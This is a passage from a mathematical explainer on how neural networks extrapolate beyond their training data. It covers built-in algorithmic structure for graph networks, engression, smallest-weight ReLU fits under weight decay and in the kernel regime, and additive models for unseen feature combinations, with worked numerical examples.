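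One can also test growth along a ray directly, by multiplying an input by 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on and recording how much the output changes at each doubling. If the output follows a sloping straight line, each change is twice the one before. If the output levels off, the changes eventually shrink, typically by half each time. The test is reliable only over the range it covers. For the network above with the constant 1,000, the changes keep almost doubling up to an input of 100, although the output can never exceed 1,000.

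## Building the right non-linear steps into the model

If the target curves beyond the data, a ReLU network's straight continuation is wrong, and more examples from the same range won't fix it. The usual remedy is to build the non-linear part of the calculation into the model, so that training only has to find linear functions. Xu and colleagues turned this idea into a hypothesis called linear algorithmic alignment, which concerns networks made of trained modules joined by fixed operations. If such a network would compute the target exactly with the right linear function in place of each module, then under the hypothesis there is some training set, left unspecified, inside the training support from which gradient descent learns the target everywhere, to any desired accuracy.

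### Shortest paths

Their main example is finding the shortest distance from a source to every node of a graph, which is a set of nodes joined by edges of given lengths. The Bellman–Ford algorithm starts with 0 at the source and a very large number elsewhere, then repeats one update:

$$d_k(u)=\min_{v\in N(u)}\big[d_{k-1}(v)+w(v,u)\big].$$

Here $w(v,u)$ is the length of the edge from $v$ to $u$, and $N(u)$ contains $u$ and its neighbours, with $w(u,u) = 0$. After $k$ rounds, $d_k(u)$ is the length of the shortest path to $u$ with at most $k$ edges.

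A graph neural network has almost the same form. In each round, a small trained module processes the numbers from each neighbour, and a fixed operation combines the results. If that operation is the minimum, the module only has to learn to add $d_{k-1}(v)$ and $w(v,u)$. Addition is linear, so a ReLU module trained on suitable data can still add correctly when edges are longer than those it was trained on.

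Most graph networks add up the results instead, and this fails on long routes. Suppose the module receives the length of each route into a node. Beyond its last bend, its output is $az+b$ for a route of length $z$, so routes of 30 and 50 give the same total as two routes of 40, $80a+2b$, although the shortest distance is 30 in the first case and 40 in the second. Inside the training range, the module's bends can give such cases different totals.

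Xu and colleagues trained graph networks on graphs of 20 to 40 nodes with edge lengths from 1 to 5, and tested them on graphs of 50 to 70 nodes with lengths up to 10. Networks that took the minimum extrapolated well, but those that summed did not. Errors also rose if the training graphs were very sparse or very dense. The larger test graphs didn't require a longer calculation, because every source was close enough to its target for three rounds to suffice.

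Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, prove an error bound that holds for graphs of any size. Their simplest network has five parameters and is trained on eight graphs with one or two edges each. If every output on those graphs is within $\epsilon/20$ of the correct value, then on any graph the network performs one Bellman–Ford round with a relative error of at most $\epsilon$, plus an absolute error of at most $\epsilon$. The proof works because a ReLU network this small has only four linear pieces, and eight graphs are enough to determine them.

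For larger networks they add a penalty for every non-zero weight. If the penalised loss is close enough to its minimum, the network computes a fixed number of rounds on any graph, with a relative error proportional to the remaining gap. Gradient descent can't directly minimise the number of non-zero weights, so their experiments penalised the sum of the weights' absolute values, and the trained networks extrapolated. But as Fetrat Qharabagh, Back de Luca and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks*, no theorem guarantees that ordinary training gets close enough to the minimum.

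### Which training graphs are enough

Xu and colleagues prove their hypothesis for a simpler task, finding a graph's maximum degree (the largest number of neighbours any node has). The network sums over each node's neighbours, then takes the maximum over all nodes. Their Theorem 3 assumes the kernel regime and identical features on every node. Each training graph gives four numbers: its maximum degree, its minimum degree, and each of these multiplied by the number of nodes that have it. If these lists of four numbers span four-dimensional space, the network learns to compute the maximum degree exactly for every graph.

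Their proof uses a network with linear modules, for which a shorter argument gives a weaker condition. A hidden unit with weight $w$ multiplies each node's degree by $w$ and takes the maximum over the nodes. If $w$ is positive the result is $w$ times the maximum degree, and if $w$ is negative it is $w$ times the minimum degree. So whatever its weights, the network computes

$$f=\alpha\cdot(\text{maximum degree})+\beta\cdot(\text{minimum degree}).$$

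Two training graphs can settle $\alpha$ and $\beta$. A graph with maximum 3 and minimum 1 requires $3\alpha+\beta=3$, and a graph where every node has degree 2 requires $2\alpha+2\beta=2$, so $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$. Any network of this type that fits both graphs is correct on all graphs, however it was trained. (The theorem asks for four numbers because its proof counts tied nodes repeatedly in a derivative where they should count once.)

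If all the training graphs are cycles, every node has degree 2, and any $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that sum to 1 will fit. In the experiments, networks trained on graphs of 20 to 30 nodes were tested on graphs of 50 to 100, and errors were higher after training on cycles, ladders or graphs where every degree was 4. Xu and colleagues also report good extrapolation after training on complete graphs, in which every node is joined to every other. They say the theorem predicts this, but it doesn't, because the maximum and minimum degree of a complete graph are always equal, so neither condition holds.

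As expected, networks that summed over the nodes instead of taking the maximum did badly. But when all nodes have identical features, this comparison is weak evidence about extrapolation. The sum of all the degrees is twice the number of edges, so these networks could only guess the maximum degree from the number of edges, even on graphs like those in training.

### Re-encoded inputs and matched units

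The non-linear step can also go into the inputs. Xu and colleagues trained graph networks to predict the next velocity of each of three stars moving under gravity. Given raw masses, positions and velocities, the networks failed on unseen masses and distances. The researchers then supplied one more quantity for each pair of stars,

$$\frac{m_v\,(x_v-x_u)}{|x_v-x_u|^3},$$

where $m_v$ is the mass of the other star and $x_u$ and $x_v$ are the two positions. This adds no information, since the network already had the masses and positions. But the new velocity is now just the old one plus a constant times the sum of these terms, and extrapolation improved considerably.

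The re-encoded inputs were still far outside the training range. In training, the stars were at least 30 metres apart, so the heaviest one, at 100 kg, produced a term of size at most 0.11. At 1 metre, the closest distance in the test set, its term is 100. The networks did better because the researchers had supplied Newton's law of gravitation up to a constant, which left only a linear function to learn.

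A third option is to choose units that resemble the target. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, networks of tanh units extrapolated tanh functions but not others, and only when the training range was wide. Their training data ran from −100 to 100, where tanh is flat almost everywhere, so outside that range the network mostly had to keep its output constant. Cosine units were so hard to train that the results include only networks with an average training error below 100%.

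Quadratic units worked for quadratic targets in two-layer networks, but not in four-layer ones. A two-layer network of such units is a quadratic polynomial, and enough data points determine it everywhere. A four-layer network is a polynomial of degree eight. An error of 0.001 in the coefficient of $x^8$ changes the output by at most 0.001 on the training range from −1 to 1, but by about 390 at $x=5$, the edge of the test range.

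Rocha and colleagues found a similar problem with sine units. Their target was $\sin(x^2+y^2)$, so the units matched the sine but not the squares inside it. The training data lay at distances of 1 to 2.2 from the origin. Sine units fitted this data 10 to 100 times more closely than ReLU units, but their error was 1.10 to 1.31 at distances between 2.2 and 4. Always predicting 0 would have done better, since its error is never more than 1.

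### Noise that reaches past the data

Engression, a regression method introduced in *Engression* (Shen and Meinshausen, 2023), doesn't require the user to know the non-linear function, but it relies on an assumption about where noise enters. Ordinary regression assumes $Y=g(X)+\eta$, with the noise $\eta$ added to the output of the function $g$. The responses at an input $x$ then carry information about $g$ only at $x$, as *Progression* (2024) explains. Engression assumes $Y=g(X+\eta)$, with the noise added to the input, so some responses observed at the edge of the data are values of $g$ beyond the edge.

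Suppose that $g(z)=z^2$, that the inputs run from 2 to 4, and that the noise added to each input before applying $g$ is uniform between −1 and 1. We know in advance only that $g$ is increasing and that the median noise is zero. The median response at each input $x$ is then $g(x)$, so the medians give us the curve up to $g(4)=16$. The largest responses at $x=3$ are also 16, which is $g(4)$, so the largest noise must be 1. The largest responses at $x=4$ are 25, so $g(5)=25$. The other upper percentiles at $x=4$ give us the curve between 4 and 5.

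Shen and Meinshausen prove that this works in general, given unlimited data. If $g$ is smooth, non-linear and strictly monotone, and the noise is symmetric and independent of the input, engression recovers $g$ up to the largest training input plus the largest possible noise, so larger noise extends the range. Under the same conditions, the error of ordinary regression has no upper limit just outside the data.

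The guarantee is strongest for the median. In the example, the median is known up to $x=5$, but the 90th percentile is known only up to $x=4.2$, because the 90th percentile at $x$ is $g(x+0.8)$. The mean isn't fully determined beyond $x=4$, because there it averages over some values of $g$ beyond 5. If the noise has no upper limit, the theorem covers the whole line, but estimates far from the training data depend on rare observations. Normal noise raises the input by more than four standard deviations for only about one response in 30,000.

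To use this information, the network has to learn the whole distribution of responses. Engression feeds it random numbers along with the input and trains it on

$$\mathbb{E}\,|Y-\hat Y|-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,|\hat Y-\hat Y'|,$$

where $\hat Y$ and $\hat Y'$ are two independent outputs for the same input. The first term rewards outputs close to the real response, and the second rewards spread. The loss is lowest when the outputs have the same distribution as the real responses.

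Shen and Meinshausen used air-quality data to train networks to predict one pollutant from another, with only the lowest quarter of the second pollutant's readings as training data. The networks had three to nine layers, with ten random starts for each depth. Engression stayed accurate for some distance beyond the training data before diverging moderately, while ordinary regression with the same networks gave widely scattered predictions.

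The assumption about noise is partly testable, because noise added before $g$ spreads the responses more where the curve is steeper. In the example they span 12 units at $x=3$ and 16 at $x=4$. If the noise is instead added after $g$, engression's errors can be mild. For a quadratic observed at only two inputs, Shen and Meinshausen prove that engression approaches the straight line through the two points. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) applies the assumption to features that interact, and *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) adapts it to language models.

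### Does the model have to match the mechanism?

Rocha and colleagues say that extrapolation requires structural equivalence to the mechanism behind the data. They mean that the model's parts and the ways it combines them correspond to the mechanism's, so the two agree on every valid input by construction. They call this exactness at inference and say that it is "not a theorem".

Approximate models can do well outside their data. The probabilistic weather models that beat a physics-based ensemble on record heat were fitted to data, and the ensemble also only approximates the atmosphere. Rocha and colleagues would answer that accuracy isn't enough, and that a counterexample must stay exact under shifts chosen to break it. Read that way, the criterion is close to true by definition. But they also say it would be refuted if a model's extrapolation kept improving with more data even though the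 model couldn't represent the mechanism exactly. The theorem of Adcock and colleagues comes close to showing this, though only for the best possible fit to a smooth target.

Engression is a weaker counterexample than it looks. It needs no formula for $g$, but because of the noise, some observations already reflect values of $g$ beyond the largest input, so the method in effect has data there.

The shortest-path networks are harder to classify. Suppose a trained module always returns sums that are 1% too large. Although the module is a fitted approximation, one round is wrong by only 1% on a graph of any size. After 100 rounds, however, the distances could be 2.7 times their correct values, which supports Rocha and colleagues' point that errors in fitted steps accumulate when a calculation chains them together.

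Rounding can stop errors from accumulating. Fetrat Qharabagh and colleagues train networks on single instructions written in zeros and ones, average the networks' outputs, and round each averaged output to 0 or 1 before the next round. They prove that, with high probability, very wide networks of this kind execute Bellman–Ford and many other graph algorithms without error if the number of neighbours and the memory are bounded. *Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks* (2025) used a similar method for arithmetic. Rounding makes the output exact in this setting, although Rocha and colleagues argue that rounding a fitted network's output doesn't make it exact.

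Their stronger argument is that somebody has to supply the structure. People chose the minimum in the shortest-path networks, the gravity term for the stars, and the instructions and encoding for the rounded networks. Xu and colleagues say that finding the right non-linear steps takes expertise or an extensive search, though they suggest that pretraining on unlabelled data might supply some of them. An automatic search still depends on which operations people allow it to use. Rocha and colleagues' search recovered $\sin(x^2+y^2)$ almost perfectly from data, but when they removed the sine from the allowed operations, it returned a wrong formula without warning.

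A built-in step also helps only with the part of the problem it covers. In another of their experiments, the target was $1/r^2$, where $r$ is the distance from the origin, and they built the calculation of $r$ into the networks. The error was 0.049 on familiar inputs and 0.046 at unseen angles. At unseen distances, where the answer depended on the part the networks had to learn, the error was 4.88, about twice that of networks without the built-in step.

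## Finding the smallest-weight function that fits the data

Unless someone has built the right steps into a model, its output outside the training data depends on which of the many perfect fits training selects. In the kernel regime, training selects the kernel regression fit, which minimises a norm fixed before training. Weight decay instead penalises the weights themselves. When it is weak, the network fits the data almost exactly, and the penalty favours the fit with the smallest weights. For ReLU networks with one input and one hidden layer, we can find that fit by hand.

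### Why weight decay penalises bending

Let the network be

$$f(x)=c+\sum_j a_j\max(0,\,w_jx+b_j),$$

with weight decay on the $a_j$ and $w_j$ but not on the biases, so that the penalty is $\tfrac12\sum_j(a_j^2+w_j^2)$. Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, study the smallest penalty with which a network of any width can compute a given function, or approximate it as closely as one likes. This is the function's representation cost, and it equals half the norm used for the three-point network in the first section.

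As in the three-point example, a unit's smallest penalty equals the size of its kink, $|a_jw_j|$, because we can rescale the unit until $|a_j|=|w_j|$ without changing the function. Penalizing the weights therefore penalizes bending. A function's total penalty is at least the sum of the sizes of its slope changes, $\int|f''(x)|\,dx$, wherever they occur.

A straight line has no kinks, but the network still needs units to produce it. For instance, $x=\max(0,x)-\max(0,-x)$, which costs 2. To account for this, look at the final slopes on the two sides. A unit with positive $w_j$ adds $a_j|w_j|$ to the final slope on the right and nothing on the left. A unit with negative $w_j$ adds $-a_j|w_j|$ on the left and nothing on the right. The sum of the two final slopes therefore can't exceed the cost either. Savarese and colleagues prove that the larger of these two lower bounds is the exact cost:

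$$R(f)=\max\left(\int|f''(x)|\,dx,\;\big|f'(-\infty)+f'(+\infty)\big|\right).$$

The bound is achievable because a left-facing unit, a right-facing unit or a mixture of the two can make the same kink with the same total weight. Changing the mixture can set the sum of the final slopes to any value between $-\int|f''|$ and $+\int|f''|$. The network needs extra units only if the required sum lies outside that range.

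### Hanin's procedure

*Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D* (Hanin, 2021) adds a linear term $ax+b$ that weight decay does not penalise. In practice this is a skip connection from the input to the output. The penalty is then only $\int|f''|$, which is zero for straight lines.

Hanin describes every piecewise linear function that fits a dataset at the smallest cost. Calculate the slope between each pair of neighbouring data points. At each interior point, the curvature is positive if the slope increases there, negative if it decreases and zero if it stays the same. The function then follows four rules:

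1. Up to the second point, and from the second-to-last point onwards, it is the straight line through the two outermost points on that side.
2. Around a point with zero curvature, it is straight from the previous point to the next one.
3. Between neighbouring points with opposite curvature, it is straight.
4. Along a run of points with positive curvature, it can be any convex curve through the points. This curve can't go above the segments joining the points, or below the extended lines of the segments just before and just after the run. For negative curvature, turn everything upside down.

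(Hanin's summary of the last rule swaps the two limits, but the theorem has them the right way round.)

The points (0,0), (1,1), (2,4) and (3,9) lie on $x^2$. The slopes between neighbouring points are 1, 3 and 5, so the curvature is positive at both interior points. Every smallest-weight function that fits the points equals $x$ up to $x=1$ and $5x-6$ from $x=2$ onwards. At $x=10$ it equals 44, while $x^2$ is 100. At $x=1.5$ it can take any value from 1.5, where the two lines meet, to 2.5, the midpoint of the segment between the data points.

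Weight decay determines the output at $x=10$, far outside the data, but not at $x=1.5$, between two data points. The slope averages 1 between the first two points and 5 between the last two, so it must rise by at least 4. A total change of exactly 4 is possible only if the slope never falls and stays between 1 and 5. The slope must then equal 5 from $x=2$ onwards, but between $x=1$ and $x=2$ it can rise in any way that still fits the data.

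The continuation on each side depends only on the two outermost points on that side. A fifth point at (4,10) would change the last slope to 1 and the prediction at $x=10$ from 44 to 16. Hanin also proves that none of these functions is steeper than the steepest segment between neighbouring data points.

### The same data without the free linear term

Many networks have no skip connection from input to output, and the sum of the final slopes then matters. On the four points, continuing with slopes 1 and 5 involves kinks of total size 4, but the final slopes sum to 6, so the cost is 6. An extra kink that lowers this sum is worth its price. If the function joins the data points with straight segments and has final slopes $l$ on the left and $r$ on the right, its cost is

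$$\max\big(4+|1-l|+|5-r|,\;|l+r|\big).$$

The minimum is 5, which is reached whenever $l+r=5$ and $r$ is between 4 and 5. The prediction at $x=10$ is $9+7r$, which can be anything from 37 to 44. These two networks are at the ends of the range:

$$\begin{aligned}f_A(x)&=\max(0,x)+2\max(0,x-1)+2\max(0,x-2),\\ f_B(x)&=3-\max(0,3-x)+2\max(0,x-1)+2\max(0,x-2).\end{aligned}$$

Both functions fit all four points with weight 5, but $f_A(10)=44$ and $f_B(10)=37$. The extra kink can also be further out, since its position doesn't affect the weight. A network whose slope drops from 5 to 4 at $x=7$ has weight 5, and its value at $x=10$ is 41. Weight decay can therefore leave a kink beyond the data. It removed such a kink from the three-point network because the final slopes of $|x|$ sum to zero, so another kink could only increase the weight.

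The effect is clearer when the data lie on a straight line, such as labels 0, 1, 2 and 3 at inputs 0, 1, 2 and 3. With a free linear term, the only smallest-weight fit is $f(x)=x$, which returns 10 at $x=10$. Without that term, $f(x)=x$ has weight 2, while $\max(0,x)$ and $3-\max(0,3-x)$ each have weight 1. The first of these also returns 10 at $x=10$, but the second stays at 3 for every input above 3. Smallest-weight fits can therefore take any value from 3 to 10 at $x=10$.

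Researchers often include the free linear term because it simplifies the mathematics. Including it can change the predictions outside the data, even when it makes no difference to the fit. Boursier and Flammarion (2023), in *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity*, describe a common belief that the term doesn't alter the nature of the results, since two ReLU units can produce a linear term anyway. That may be true of the number of kinks, which is their subject, but not of extrapolation.

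### Penalising the biases as well

Weight decay may also cover the biases. A unit's smallest penalty is then $|a_j|\sqrt{w_j^2+b_j^2}$, which equals $|a_jw_j|\sqrt{1+x^2}$ for a kink at $x$. With a free linear term, Boursier and Flammarion prove that the cost of a function is

$$\int\sqrt{1+x^2}\,|f''(x)|\,dx.$$

A kink at $x=3$ now adds 3.2 times as much weight as one of the same size at the origin. They prove that exactly one function fits the data with the smallest weight. On the four points, this function has a single kink of size 4 at $x=1.5$ and a weight of 7.21, compared with 7.30 for joining the points with straight segments. Its prediction at $x=1.5$ is therefore 1.5, the lowest value that Hanin's rules allow, while the true value is 2.25. The slopes at the two ends are still 1 and 5, so the prediction at $x=10$ remains 44.

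Boursier and Flammarion prove that the smallest-weight function also has the fewest kinks of any perfect fit if the data contain no run of six or more points that curve the same way. They also give a counterexample where the data contain such a run. Data from a smooth curve such as $x^2$ often contain these runs.

They argue that the theory should include the biases even when weight decay doesn't apply to them, because gradient descent updates biases and weights in the same way. Their experiments are small but consistent with this. On one toy dataset, a network of 200 units with penalised biases had two kinks, the fewest possible, while one with unpenalised biases had scattered kinks. When the starting weights were small, both networks had few kinks.

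### Smooth curves in the kernel regime

Training a very wide network from ordinary random weights, without weight decay, gives a different function. Jin and Montúfar (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression*, show that under the usual parametrisation, training such a network changes little except the output weights. The kinks stay at their random starting positions, and gradient descent finds the fit with the smallest sum of squared changes to the output weights.

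Squaring makes it cheaper to share a bend among units. If every input weight is 1, a bend of size 4 costs 16 when one unit makes it and 4 when four neighbouring units make a quarter of it each. Under weight decay on both layers, both versions cost 4. Kernel training therefore spreads each bend as widely as it can. Jin and Montúfar prove that if the network's initial output is zero, the trained function $g$ is the fit that minimises

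$$\int\frac{g''(x)^2}{\zeta(x)}\,dx,$$

up to an error of about $1/\sqrt n$ at width $n$. Here $\zeta(x)$ depends on how many kinks start near $x$ and how steep their units are. The result holds after subtracting a suitable straight line from the labels, and approximately for the original labels.

If the starting weights and biases are uniformly distributed and the biases reach far enough, $\zeta$ is constant over the data. The trained function is then the natural cubic spline, a smooth curve that is cubic between neighbouring points and straight beyond the outermost ones. The theorem for one input covers only the range of the data, but the version for several inputs covers any bounded region and includes this spline as a special case. On the four points, the spline is 2.2 at $x=1.5$, close to the true value of 2.25. Beyond the last point its slope stays at 5.4, so it reaches 46.8 at $x=10$.

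| What selects the fit to the four points | Output at 1.5 | Output at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay, free linear term | 1.5 to 2.5 | 44 |
| Weight decay, no free linear term | 1.5 to 2.5 | 37 to 44 |
| Weight decay that includes biases, free linear term | 1.5 | 44 |
| Kernel regime, natural cubic spline | 2.2 | 46.8 |
| True value of $x^2$ | 2.25 | 100 |

Predictions in the kernel regime are also sensitive to the distribution of the starting weights and biases. If these are normally distributed with equal variance, $1/\zeta(x)$ grows like $(1+x^2)^2$, so bending is penalized more heavily away from the origin. On the three points from $|x|$, the natural cubic spline gives 4 at $x=3$, the earlier calculation with normally distributed weights gave 2.55, and weight decay gives 3.

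### Several inputs

With more than one input, each unit bends the function along a flat surface, the set of inputs where $w_j\cdot x+b_j=0$. If we rescale each $w_j$ to length 1, the penalty is again $\sum_j|a_j|$. Ongie, Soudry and colleagues (2019), in *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets*, extend the cost formula to $d$ inputs. With a free linear term, and for functions that are smooth enough and die away at infinity, the cost is

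$$\frac{1}{2(2\pi)^{d-1}}\,\Big\|\mathcal{R}\big\{(-\Delta)^{(d+1)/2}f\big\}\Big\|_1.$$

The Laplacian $\Delta$ adds up the second derivatives, and the Radon transform $\mathcal{R}$ integrates a function over every flat surface of dimension $d-1$. With one input, the cost reduces to $\int|f''|$. Ongie and colleagues also prove that no kernel has this cost as its norm, so weight decay on a two-layer network is not equivalent to kernel regression for any kernel.

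Two features of the one-input case disappear. The first is the simple correction for missing linear terms. The function $|x_1|+x_2$ has kinks of total size 2 and an average slope of 1 in the $x_2$ direction. A formula like the one above would give a minimum weight of 2, but the actual minimum is 4. The kink in $|x_1|$ can't supply any slope in the $x_2$ direction, so the network needs separate weight for each part.

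Joining the data with flat facets is no longer generally possible either. Ongie and colleagues show that for most piecewise linear functions that are zero outside a bounded region, such as a pyramid standing on flat ground, a two-layer network's weights must grow without limit as its approximation improves. For smooth bumps, the smallest sum of squared weights needed can be finite, and it doubles when the bump's width halves. Depth also matters, because Ongie and colleagues give a function of two inputs that requires unbounded weights in a two-layer network but only small weights in a network with two hidden layers.

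There is no general procedure like Hanin's for several inputs. In *When Diffusion Models Memorize*, Zeno, Manor and colleagues (2025) call the exact solution generally intractable, but they use a known solution for one special case, in which the training points are the origin and a set of points in mutually perpendicular directions. Their networks are denoisers, which diffusion models apply repeatedly to generate images. A denoiser takes a noisy version of a training point and returns the clean point, and here it must do so for every input within a small distance of that point.

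Suppose that the training points are (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1). One smallest-weight denoiser acts on each coordinate separately. Each output rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from just above 0 to just below 1, and is constant elsewhere. At (10,0) this ReLU network returns (1,0), so it levels off. As with one input, this happens because the function is already flat around each training point and stays flat beyond the data. The network also returns (1,1) unchanged, as it would a clean point, although (1,1) is the sum of two training points and not a training point itself.

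### More data, more dimensions

*Minimum-Norm Interpolation in Weighted Variation Spaces* (Li, Shi and Zhou, 2026) proves how fast smallest-norm fits approach the target function as data points fill a ball. Let $h$ be the greatest distance from any point in the ball to the nearest data point. For ReLU units, the root-mean-square error is at most proportional to $h^{3/4}$, so halving $h$ lowers the bound by about 40%. But with ten inputs, halving $h$ takes about a thousand times as much data.

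This rate can't be improved if the gap between the outermost data and the edge of the ball is proportional to $h$. A single unit that is active only in that gap fits zeros at all the data points and produces an error of this order. Such units have a small norm in the sense that Li and colleagues use, which gives less weight to bends near the edge and so differs from ordinary weight decay.

A similar discount arises when gradient descent runs without weight decay. With step size $\eta$, it can settle only at a minimum where the curvature of the loss is at most $2/\eta$, because it would keep overshooting a sharper one. Large steps therefore favour flat minima, which many researchers associate with good generalisation. Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, prove that flatness also limits how much the function bends,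 but each bend is weighted by its position, and the weight falls to zero at the edge of the data. For data spread evenly over a ball of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions, a bend at distance $t$ from the centre has a weight of about $(1-t)^{d+2}$. At $t=0.9$ this is 0.001 for $d=1$ and $10^{-12}$ for $d=10$. The weight is zero beyond the ball, so flatness places no limit on bends outside the data.

For flat minima, the gap between the training loss and the average loss on new inputs can shrink as slowly as $n^{-2/(d+1)}$, where $n$ is the number of examples and $d$ is the input dimension. At that rate, halving the gap takes about 45 times as much data when $d = 10$ and about $10^{15}$ times as much when $d = 100$. For weight-decay solutions, Liang and colleagues cite a bound of about $n^{-1/4}$ in any dimension, so halving the bound takes about 16 times as much data.

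They also trained networks on 512 noisy examples of a linear function of ten inputs. With large steps and no weight decay, each unit was active on at most about 10% of the data, and the error was 1.105. With weight decay and much smaller steps, the error was 0.055. They label these figures training errors, but the figures make sense only as errors against the noise-free function. Because the step size also changed, weight decay may not account for all of the improvement. Liang and colleagues' bounds apply only to new inputs from the same ball, including the region near its edge, although they describe the bounds as covering extrapolation.

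El Harzli, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks*, prove that replacing one training example changes a deep smallest-norm fit only slightly at most new inputs from the training distribution, if the early layers are themselves stable and the next weight matrix responds mainly to one direction. They also construct an unstable network whose early layers are stable but whose next weight matrix lacks this property.

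Outside the data, even the simplest fit can be sensitive to small errors in the labels. In the four-point example with a free linear term, raising the last label from 9 to 9.5 changes the last slope to 5.5 and the prediction at $x=10$ from 44 to 48, so the change in the prediction is eight times the change in the label. Stronger weight decay would reduce this sensitivity but fit the data less exactly.

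### When gradient descent reaches these functions

The results on smallest-weight fits describe the minimum of the penalised loss, which gradient descent may not reach because it can get stuck elsewhere. Hanin calls it plausible "but by no means obvious" that training while gradually reducing weight decay to zero leads to one of the functions the rules describe, and leaves the question open.

Experiments with one input suggest that training can find a smallest-weight function. Savarese and colleagues trained networks of 20 and 100 units on ten points with very weak weight decay. Both networks reached the smallest possible weight, 4.35, but they computed different functions between the data points, as the theory allows. Networks with two to four hidden layers also found smallest-weight functions on the same data, though this was a single example.

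Without weight decay, whether training finds the smallest-weight function that fits the data depends on the loss. For classification with cross-entropy, Boursier and Flammarion cite proofs that gradient descent approaches a smallest-norm classifier. The weights keep growing, but their proportions approach those of the smallest network that classifies every training point with a fixed margin. El Harzli and colleagues cite some of the same work to claim more broadly that gradient descent with very small steps converges to a smallest-norm perfect fit. That claim is too broad because the cited results don't cover regression.

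In regression with squared error, the fitted function depends on the size of the starting weights. Large starting weights in a wide network lead to the kernel regime and its smooth curves. From weights close to zero, gradient descent converges to piecewise linear functions, a result that *Gradient Dynamics of Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks* (2019) rederives for networks with one input. But these functions don't necessarily have the smallest norm. Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2022), in *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks for square loss*, found a tendency towards the smallest norm when the training inputs are at right angles to one another, and conjectured that it holds more generally. Chistikov and colleagues proved in 2023 that gradient descent sometimes finds the fit with the fewest kinks, even when another fit has smaller weights.

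Noise in training can have the same effect as weight decay. Hanin cites a result on stochastic gradient descent with random noise added to the labels at each step. For networks with a free linear term, this noise favours exactly the perfect fits that Hanin's rules describe.

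## Predicting outputs on unseen combinations of familiar features

In the medical dataset from the first section, the young patients were on high doses and the old patients were on low doses. The new patient was old and on a high dose. The output for this patient depends on how the network combines the effects of age and dose.

Suppose the old patients on low doses have a response of 1, and the young patients on high doses have a response of 2. An additive model assigns a number to each age group and each dose, and predicts their sum. It can fit both responses and still predict anything for an old patient on a high dose. For example, adding 5 to the number for "old" and subtracting 5 from the number for "low dose" leaves the fit unchanged but raises this prediction by 5.

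Adding young patients on low doses to the data removes this freedom. If their response is 0, every additive model that fits the data predicts $1+2-0=3$ for an old patient on a high dose. The general test for two features that each take finitely many values uses a graph with a point for every value of each feature and a line between two points if the dataset contains that combination. The data determine an additive model's prediction for a new combination exactly when a path connects its two points.

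### When additive models extrapolate

Neural networks don't have to be additive. Let $x_1$ be 0 for young and 1 for old, and let $x_2$ be 0 for a low dose and 1 for a high one. The two-layer ReLU network

$$f(x)=x_1+2x_2+c\cdot\max(0,\,x_1+x_2-1)$$

fits all three kinds of patient for every value of $c$, because its last unit is off for each of them. For the new patient it returns $3+c$. Units like this one are the reason two-layer networks come with no guarantee outside the training support, which is where Dong and Ma start.

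Their guarantee for additive models, mentioned in the first section, allows each term in $f(x)=\sum_i f_i(x_i)$ to be any function. Each $x_i$ can be a single feature or a group of features, so age could interact with sex if the two form one group. The guarantee requires each feature or group to keep roughly its training distribution. It also requires the covariance of the features to be well-conditioned, which means that no weighted sum of the features is nearly constant in the training data.

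A short argument shows why these conditions are enough. Let $h$ be the difference between the fitted function and the true one. If both are additive, then $h=c+\sum_i h_i(x_i)$, where $c$ is a constant and each of the $k$ terms $h_i$ averages zero over the training distribution $P$. The danger is that large terms cancel on the training data and stop cancelling elsewhere. Suppose that they can't cancel too well, so that for some $\lambda>0$

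$$\mathbb{E}_P\Big[\big(\textstyle\sum_i h_i\big)^2\Big]\ge\lambda\sum_i\mathbb{E}_P[h_i^2].$$

Now take a new distribution $Q$ with the same distribution for each feature. The average of each $h_i^2$ stays the same, because it involves only one feature. At worst the $k$ terms all reinforce one another, so the square of their sum is at most $k$ times the sum of their squares. Putting these together gives

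$$\mathbb{E}_Q[h^2]\le\frac{k}{\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_P[h^2].$$

With two features, $\lambda$ is 1 minus the largest correlation between any function of the first and any function of the second. For normally distributed features, that largest correlation is the absolute value of the ordinary correlation. A correlation of 0.9 therefore allows the squared error to grow by a factor of 20, and 0.99 allows a factor of 200. If the three kinds of patient are equally common, age and dose have a correlation of −0.5, and the factor is 4.

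For other distributions, a low correlation between the raw features is not enough. If $x_1$ is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and $x_2=x_1^2$, the two features are uncorrelated, but the additive function $x_1^2-x_2$ is zero on all the training data and 1 at the new combination $(1,0)$. The correlation between functions of the features must also be low.

The bound also applies only to the average squared error over all new patients. If only 1% of them are old and on high doses, the squared error for that group can be up to 100 times the bound. The most serious limitation is that both the true function and the fitted one must be additive. If old patients respond unusually strongly to high doses, data from the first three kinds of patient won't show it.

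### Features that interact

Bilinear models combine two features differently. They learn a list of numbers for each value of each feature, then multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products. *Tackling Combinatorial Distribution Shift* (2023) treats predicting unseen combinations as filling in the missing entries of a table, and gives conditions under which bilinear models recover those entries as the data grow. Its results allow whole blocks of the table to be missing, whereas classical results assume that the missing entries are scattered at random.

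The choice of rule changes the prediction even when the fit is perfect. Suppose the three known responses are 1 for young patients on low doses, 2 for old patients on low doses and 3 for young patients on high doses. For an old patient on a high dose, an additive model predicts $2+3-1=4$, and a bilinear model with one number per feature value predicts $2\times3/1=6$. A bilinear model with two numbers per feature value can fit the same three responses and predict any number for the fourth.

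*Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* handles even sparser datasets, in which only one feature is active at a time. For example, someone may have tested two drugs separately and want to know the effect of taking both. The method extends engression, the regression technique described earlier, which assumes that noise enters before the non-linear function. In the simplest case, the response is $Y=g(\beta_1x_1+\beta_2x_2+\eta)$, where $\eta$ is the noise.

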